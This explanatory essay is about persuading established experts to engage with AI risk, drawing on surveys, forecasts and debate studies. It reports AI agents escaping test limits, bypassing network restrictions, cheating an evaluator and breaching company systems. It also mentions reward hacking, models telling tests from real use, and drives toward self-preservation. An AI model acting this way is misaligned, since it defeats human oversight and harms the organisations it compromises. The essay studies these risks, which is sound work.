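# Persuading established experts to engage with AI risk

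## Who the experts are and what it means for them to engage

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes large-scale harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A community of researchers, funders and organisers has treated it as a serious problem since the early 2000s. For much of that time, its members have tried to interest people with established reputations in other areas, such as economists, biologists, lawyers, security specialists and computer scientists who work on other topics. Some want the expert's agreement, while others want criticism or a capable person to take up a research problem. "Engagement" does not require agreement and means any step from hearing the case out to criticising it in print, changing one's research or recruiting others.

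The worry is older than the community. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about machines that outpace the people who set their objectives, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, the first dedicated organisations appeared between 2000 and 2012, in close contact with transhumanism, the movement that hopes to enhance human beings through technology. This association probably did little for the subject's standing in universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter (2015), and the technical paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) brought the subject closer to ordinary research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and a year later 28 countries signed a declaration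 at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. In 2026 an international writing team and a United Nations panel each published scientific assessments that cover loss of control.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made the best-known attempt to show expert concern. It released a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The cryptographer Martin Hellman and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI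 executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might "open up discussion". The statement's brevity made it easy to sign, but it also limits what anyone can infer from a signature, because the statement gives no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would come about. Some of the signatories also run the companies that build the systems.

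The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a better sign of how established the subject has become. Over 100 experts contributed, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The senior advisers include Hinton, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. A disclaimer states that contributing did not mean endorsing every line. The report describes open disagreement among experts about loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some find outcomes as bad as extinction plausible, and others find them implausible. According to the report, systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control.

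Events that summer gave some reason to doubt that judgement. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) broke out of the limits of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, described how the agents bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel, which has 40 members appointed by the General Assembly, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that three long-discussed conditions had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. However,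 the panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is a lower bar than the near-irreversible scenarios in the February report. The panel gave no probability or date for severe loss of control.

### Three audiences

"Established expert" covers at least three kinds of people, and an approach that suits one may fail with another.

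Machine learning researchers outside AI safety can test many of the technical claims themselves, and they have often seen earlier predictions about AI fail or come true early. Specialists in other disciplines know less about AI systems but more about something the argument depends on. A biologist can judge whether a model would meaningfully help someone make a pathogen. A security engineer can judge whether a containment scheme would hold, and an economist can judge whether competition would lead firms to hand over control to AI. A lawyer may see AI risk as entirely a question of liability.

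The third group is senior figures whose opinions shape funding and reputations, such as prize-winners, heads of institutes, editors and members of national academies. They may also belong to either of the other groups, as Hinton and Acemoglu do, but advocates seek them out partly for their influence on colleagues. This group has the least direct evidence about it. Studies of persuasion on AI risk have mostly recruited students, ordinary conference authors or forecasters, and it is unclear how far the results apply to a professor with thirty years of published positions to defend.

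### The argument in six steps

The case that advocates put to these people has many versions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave one of the clearest, as a set of claims about the world by 2070, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attached a label to each. In plainer words:

1. **Possibility.** People will be able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that plan and act on their own and are powerful enough to matter. *(Often disputed.)*
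2. **Incentives.** They will have strong reasons to do so.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. Building aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. *(Often disputed.)*
4. **Power-seeking.** Some of those misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. *(Often disputed.)*
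5. **Disempowerment.** The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power. *(Often disputed.)*
6. **Catastrophe.** That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something equally permanent. *(Disputed mainly by philosophers.)*

Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of six probabilities. A hypothetical reader who gives every step 80 per cent would reach a product of about 26 per cent. A second reader who agrees on five steps but gives power-seeking only 5 per cent would end up below 2 per cent. Discussing how fast AI is improving would not address their disagreement, which is about power-seeking. A low product also doesn't rule out other AI risks, because the six steps describe only one route to disaster and leave out, for instance, people using AI to make weapons.

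Bengio and colleagues trace experts' disagreement about AI risk to differing expectations about future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. Some sceptics think AI will never gain the abilities needed to threaten humanity. Others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A few philosophers accept the rest of the argument but deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe.

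Step 3 rests on several observed difficulties. Developers train systems by rewarding behaviour, and the reward is usually a stand-in for what they want. Thorstad cites an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded when few of them looked dry to it. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. Checking for such faults is getting harder because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

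Thorstad answers that these examples involve very simple systems, and argues that modern language models understand a great deal about what people want. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. That is weak evidence about how agents behave when carrying out tasks, since a model that can state a norm may still break it to complete a task. The agents in OpenAI's tests were also not simple systems. But Thorstad also wants evidence of misalignment severe enough that a system would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals, and a breach of two companies' computers falls far short of that.

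### Why many goals might reward power

Step 4 depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he reasoned from microeconomics that an efficient goal-directed system would acquire such drives without anyone programming them in. Bostrom later named the thesis. The best-remembered version is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) qualifies it by pointing out that a coffee-fetching machine needs to survive only until the coffee arrives, so the worry concerns systems with broad, long-running goals.

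Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in 2021. They showed that, in a wide class of environments, the best strategies for most randomly chosen goals tend to lead to states that keep many options open. They call this tendency power-seeking.

Philosophers still debate how much follows from this. Thorstad separates three claims that advocates often conflate. The first is that power would help an agent reach a wide range of goals, the second and stronger is that many agents would actually pursue power, and the strongest is that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for AI risk requires the strongest claim,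 and in his view neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

Other results are mixed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the instrumental convergence thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because without knowing an agent's final goals one often cannot say which of its options gives it more power. The thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the agents that worry people most. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and keeping choices open, but none towards self-preservation. The strong version of instrumental convergence therefore remains unproved, but not refuted, and mathematicians and philosophers would be right to object if an advocate presented it as settled.

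### A ladder of engagement

It helps to separate six things an expert might do, roughly in order of what they cost:

1. hear the case;
2. treat it as a legitimate subject, for example by letting a student work on it;
3. criticise it publicly;
4. sign a statement;
5. change their own research;
6. bring in others.

The order is only approximate, since a careful published critique takes far more work than a signature, and some people sign without ever having studied the argument. The gaps between rungs are also uneven. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, reported in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* that even people who agreed the problem was very big and knew they could contribute "rarely change their actions". That is one person's recollection, with no comparison group, but it is a reason not to assume that experts who agree will act.

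Public criticism belongs on the ladder of engagement because, in fairness, an expert who examines the case for AI risk and rejects it has engaged with it. If engagement required agreement, every dissenting expert would count as a failure of outreach, whatever the merits of the dissent. Thorstad easily qualifies because he restates the argument in its proponents' terms, names the step he rejects and gives his reasons.

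In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the UN panel's brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about the model. In their view, the agents did what their makers had built them to do, because they had a fixed goal, weak rules and no legitimate way to reach the goal. They also object to words such as "willingly" for the output of a language model. They do not deny the breach or dismiss the harm, but they want liability law to deal with it and think a contested story about catastrophe distracts from that. The mathematician Ann Dooms likewise questioned the human-like framing of the incident, in a newspaper column that her university, VUB in Brussels, republished.

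Dismissing the argument without looking at it does not count as examining it, and neither does endorsing it after looking only at the list of other signatories.

### Why advocates want senior people, and why some doubt the effort

The most obvious reason to engage established experts is a shortage of senior researchers. According to a forum post titled *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety*, the field had many potential junior researchers and several programmes for them, but senior researchers seemed to be the bottleneck. Experienced researchers know how to choose a problem, supervise others and recognise a result that will not hold up. Outsiders also bring scrutiny. A community that mostly reviews its own work can keep relying on a weak argument for years, and philosophers' recent critical examination of instrumental convergence is a fair example of what outside attention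 can do. Established academics also sit on hiring committees, review papers and grant applications, and decide what doctoral students may safely work on. Finally, they can lend the field credibility, but this reason needs the most care, because people may trust a claim that a famous expert has endorsed without checking.

The doubts come mostly from inside the community, and mostly from forum posts and journalism rather than measurement. One is that standards will be diluted. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI safety*, another forum post, suspected that a university given money for a chair in AI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add the words "AGI safety" to the press release. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The commenter worried much less about funding a particular project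 under a particular professor.

Speed is another obstacle to engagement. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who expect human-level AI soon and see little point in spending months on a paper. It also reports a perception among academics that work on the most advanced models must be done inside companies, which makes their own contribution feel less relevant. A professor who needs three years to redirect a laboratory may be too late if the advocates' short forecasts are right. If those forecasts are wrong, the delay matters little, and slow academic review is a good part of what the professor has to offer.

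The last doubt is that AI safety work may speed up the AI race by drawing more talent into making AI more capable. A commenter under *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a forum page, raised this possibility as a hypothetical in a longer exchange and gave no figures. The mechanism is still easy to believe, because a gifted mathematician who comes to think that AI will soon transform the world has a reason to work on its safety and also a reason to help build it.

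## Finding out what experts already believe about AI risk

Two economists who both call AI risk exaggerated may reject different steps of the argument. One may think human-level AI is fifty years away, while the other expects it within ten but trusts courts and regulators to cope. Calling both of them sceptics hides this difference.

Four questions bring out most of these differences: when the expert expects very capable AI, whether it would be a tool or an agent with its own aims, how bad the worst realistic outcome would be, and who is already dealing with the risk. Surveys show which answers are common, though not what a particular professor thinks. Mistakes in some surveys also show what to avoid when asking.

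### Tool or agent

Most surveys of AI specialists collect dates and probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind those estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and received 111 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, with a median of roughly five years' experience in machine learning, so few were senior professors. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study.

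Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from objections AI experts had raised in earlier interviews, and defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average, academics | Average, safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
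| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 3.29 | 4.29 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
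| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |

Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that others overstate the risks. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect AI to have a drive to preserve itself and to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. But the evidence for two separate camps is fairly thin. Field treated two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is weak, and the average answers to most statements were near the middle of the scale. Many respondents probably held some beliefs from each cluster.

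The differences between professions may be more useful to someone preparing for a conversation. Academics and safety researchers gave similar answers on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but very different answers on whether people could always turn the system off. An academic who already expects such drives doesn't need to hear the case for instrumental convergence, so asking about shutdown would reach the disagreement sooner. This evidence is tentative because the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests a group of only seven people.

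If the same people rated both statements, the figures of 77 and 42 per cent mean that at least 19 per cent agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI is too far away to worry about. These views are compatible, since a person can fear AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks without expecting AGI. But an advocate may easily mistake an expert's concern about catastrophic risk for concern about loss of control.

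### Does scepticism come from not knowing the arguments?

Field thinks some of it does, and the survey's best-known number seems to support this. According to the abstract, only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. The detailed results are less striking, with 21 per cent claiming to know the idea fairly well or well, 63 per cent having at most heard of it, and the rest knowing a little. Specialists are often unfamiliar with technical terms from their own area too. In the same sample, 43 per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name, as the 51 per cent who expected self-preservation drives show.

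People who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight well (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Field calls the link strong in the conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

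The correlation also doesn't establish the direction of cause. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about alignment than people who find the subject silly. Only about twenty respondents knew instrumental convergence well, and the seven or so safety researchers could make up a third of them. These researchers chose the field because they were concerned, then learned its vocabulary by working in it. Nine in ten people did not reply, so the sample may also contain too many who already found the subject interesting.

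Field's survey included an experiment that is relevant to the causal claim. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned short texts, then rated the nine statements again. One text was an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Another came from Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies in general, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of rapid AI progress. The comparison text was a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

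Eighty-seven people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Readers liked Russell's excerpt best. One reader of a forecast built on trend lines objected that "Trends are not indicitave of the future", which is a reasoned objection rather than a sign of ignorance. If scepticism came mainly from a lack of information, one might expect the readings to reduce it. But they took less than five minutes, and groups this small could reliably reveal only a large effect, so the experiment is only weak evidence against Field's explanation.

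AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran a much larger survey of published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods, Grace (2025) looked separately at the 2023 respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. This is some evidence against the view that people dismiss the risk because they have never considered it. However, 5 per cent is a round number that many people may pick when unsure, and people can think about a subject without knowing its literature. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a forum post, found in the 2022 data that researchers who had thought more about the subject were more concerned, though again it did not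 show which came first.

Sceptics have a similar explanation for the other side's views. In 2023, 55 per cent of the researchers who answered a question on this attributed people's concerns about future AI "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Both explanations are convenient for the people who hold them. An expert may have missed the best version of the argument, or may know it well and have found a fault in it. You can find out by asking what they have read and where they think the argument goes wrong.

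### When, and what would follow

A person's timeline is their estimate of when some level of AI will arrive, and it depends heavily on the level and on how the question is worded. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked some of them when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. They asked others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

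The form of the question also mattered. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would have an even chance of being able to do all tasks. The answer was 17 years away when they gave people a probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away when they gave people a year and asked for a probability. These forecasts predate three years of fast progress. Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from the 2024 survey were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not listed them on its blog by May 2026.

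In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a more current series, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks the same people for forecasts about AI. The institute can later check many of these forecasts against events. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. More than half of the computer scientists and about four-fifths of the economists were professors, so the panel provides some of the best evidence about what established experts believe. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the public.

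The panel's first three rounds gave little support to the popular belief that economists doubt AI progress and people in AI companies expect it. The institute compared the professions on each question, and 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts disagreed widely, but their professions predicted their views poorly. These questions concerned AI progress and adoption; the institute has published no such breakdown for its 2026 forecasts of major risks.

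One early result from the panel needs a correction. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panel members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows why that share can differ from the chance of rapid progress. Suppose, adapting titotal's example, that an expert gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 per cent to choose it mistakenly if it does not. Her best forecast of the share is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 per cent.

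The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, arguing that researchers can score a forecast of a vote, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. titotal acknowledged that this was one question out of 18 and did not undermine the whole report. Still, nobody can be sure which question the respondents thought they were answering, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Someone talking to an expert can avoid this confusion by asking separately what the expert believes and what colleagues would say.

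For economists, timelines may not even be the main disagreement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts by 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers invited well-known economists, including Nobel laureates, as well as specialists in AI and technological change. The 69 economists are a small fraction of the more than one thousand invited, so they may be an unusual group even after the researchers adjusted for who replied.

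The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises a study in which economists gave a combined 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and AI experts gave 62 per cent. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete coding tasks that would take a person five days and can run research laboratories with some supervision. Even so, the economists expected growth and employment to stay fairly close to their historical trends. In the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks, their median forecast for annual American growth was only about 3.5 per cent. They pointed to slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and ageing populations.

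Karger and colleagues then separated the sources of disagreement and found that experts differed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The study measured economic effects, not extinction, but its lesson probably applies to conversations about extinction risk too. An economist may accept everything an advocate says about AI capabilities and still expect the world to look much as it does now, so a better question is what would happen if those capabilities arrived.

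### How bad the worst case is

In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. Seniority made little difference, although the reanalysis of the 2022 data had found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more concerned than those with more. An advocate therefore has little reason to assume that a senior researcher is a sceptic.

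"Catastrophe" can also mean very different things, as the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The institute also asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert gave this a 1 per cent chance by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures rose to 5 and 10 per cent. The same person can thus consistently think that a serious AI disaster is more likely than not, that the death of a tenth of humanity is unlikely, and that the second judgement depends on how fast AI advances. (The panel has revised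 some of its expectations since 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* records.)

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study published in June 2026, produced higher numbers. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasoning and may revise their answers. This one asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of risk. They came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome within five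 years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. It gave AI with dangerous capabilities the highest severity rating and a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Even with practical safeguards in place, it put the chance above 10 per cent for five risks.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Experts on the institute's panel gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller kind of disaster would come by 2031, if it came by 2050 at all. Multiplying that by the 62 per cent chance they gave for 2050 yields roughly 15 per cent. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to a single category of risk, with the same financial threshold and a far higher threshold for deaths. Method may explain some of the gap, because the institute's figures are medians and the Delphi figures are averages, which a few very worried people can pull upwards. The Delphi definition also covered harms that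 build up gradually or can't be counted. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers state that it had no influence on the analysis.

The format in which people answer can also greatly change their estimates. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was about 1 in 15 million. An expert's answer of "5 per cent" is therefore weak evidence of what that person believes. It is better to ask first what bad outcome the expert has in mind and how it would come about. Several of Field's respondents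 worried about companies misusing AI or about slow damage to society, and thought talk of rogue machines distracted from both.

People who attend events about AI risk are especially unrepresentative of their profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 per cent. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 5 per cent on a similar question. The wording and the dates differed, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

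### Who is dealing with it

An expert can take the risk seriously and still see no reason to act. In the 2023 survey, researchers read a summary of Russell's warning that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for, which may not be what you want. Fifty-four per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Since 70 per cent also wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, some respondents presumably expected other people to do the work.

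The Delphi panel placed most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. A biologist or a lawyer might conclude from this that the right people are already handling the problem, or that they need outside help. Experts on the institute's panel also disagreed about whether society would react in time. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

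Trust in institutions is a substantive view, and an expert in regulation may have better reasons for it than the advocate has for doubting it. But "somebody will deal with it" is too vague to discuss. The advocate can ask who would notice the danger first and what power they would have to stop it, so that both people have a specific claim to examine.

The questions below work best when the advocate asks them in the expert's own terms and before offering a view. Otherwise, the expert may give the answer they think the advocate wants.

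| What the expert may believe | A question that reveals it |
|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to matter | What would AI have to do before you worried, and when might it do that? |
| Capable AI is coming, but its effects will be ordinary | Suppose AI outperformed people at most work by 2030. What would change in your field? |
| AI is a tool that people can switch off | If a system had a reason to avoid being shut down, what would stop it? |
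| The serious harms are misuse or slow social damage | What is the worst outcome you take seriously, and how would it come about? |
| Companies or governments are handling it | Who would notice the danger first, and what could they do about it? |
| The argument fails at a particular step | Which version of the argument have you read, and where does it go wrong? |

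## Why argument alone seldom moves confident experts

Experts who hold a confident view and have already heard the case rarely change their minds much when an advocate argues for the step they reject. Part of the reason is arithmetic, and it applies even to someone who is perfectly open-minded.

### The arithmetic of a confident prior

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering new evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a prior, is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. To get the new odds, you multiply the old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

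An expert who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century at 0.1 per cent is giving it odds of 1 to 999. Moving to 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, would take a likelihood ratio of 999 ÷ 9 = 111, meaning evidence 111 times as likely if the catastrophe will happen as if it won't.

Arguments are seldom strong evidence, because clever people can also build a persuasive case for something false. Suppose a persuasive case is twice as likely to exist if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. An expert who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent should then raise it to about 0.2 per cent on hearing one. The advocate will probably see this as no movement, although the expert has responded correctly. Evidence can accumulate, and ten independent pieces, each 1.6 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming, would together be about 110 times as likely. But ten essays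 that rest on the same premise aren't independent, and an expert who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change their estimate on hearing it again.

The same logic applies to how experts expect their own views to change. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone whose probability is now 0.1 per cent therefore can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of it rising above 1 per cent.

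Bayes' rule does not show that 0.1 per cent was a sensible prior. The answer format can change people's estimates so much that some tiny numbers may reflect the format more than a firm belief. Someone who has never thought about the subject may have no real prior to defend.

### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most thorough test of argument on this subject. It was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out what would settle their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in detail in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

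The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and only two were domain experts, so the study is mainly about skilled generalists and only indirectly about professors. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety work and paid for the study, recommended many of them.

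Sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive and questioned specialists, including some from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes. Moderators stepped in when online discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

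Over eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics changed their odds as if they had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the concerned group as if they had seen evidence of about 1.3 in the other direction. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 208 times at the end.

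Even these small shifts had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the policy response to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were paying attention. One of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which is closer to being persuaded by an argument. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without the debates.

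Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and each group's list for its opponents largely matched the opponents' own. Both groups included, for example, the sceptics' point that killing every human is very hard. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, though some still felt misunderstood. Participants may also have been able to summarise an argument without fully grasping it. Still, 80 hours of contact is a much harder test than the five-minute readings that had no significant effect in Field's experiment.

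The choice of participants matters more for interpreting the result. The institute picked sceptics who had taken part in an earlier tournament on the same risks and had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1 per cent. This excluded anyone the arguments had already moved above that level. The study therefore tested people who had resisted the case once, so it can't show how an expert would respond on first hearing it.

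### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have answers by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if the event happened.

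Rosenberg and colleagues first scored how much an answer would teach one person. In their example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25 per cent and gives some event a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. The two must average out to her present view:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A question scores higher the further its two possible estimates lie from 25 per cent, with each estimate weighted by its likelihood. The scale is logarithmic, so a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent can count for more than one from 15 to 18 per cent. The researchers then compare the score with that of a perfect crystal ball, which would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. The question in the example scores roughly 5 per cent of the crystal ball's value. The median for each participant's own best question was 5.3 per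 cent in the concerned group and 9.5 per cent among the sceptics.

The second score measures how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people, since an answer can teach both of them something and still leave them as far apart as before. The question that did best on this score was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Among the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, the middle pair was "Blake" and "Yael" (both aliases).

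| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
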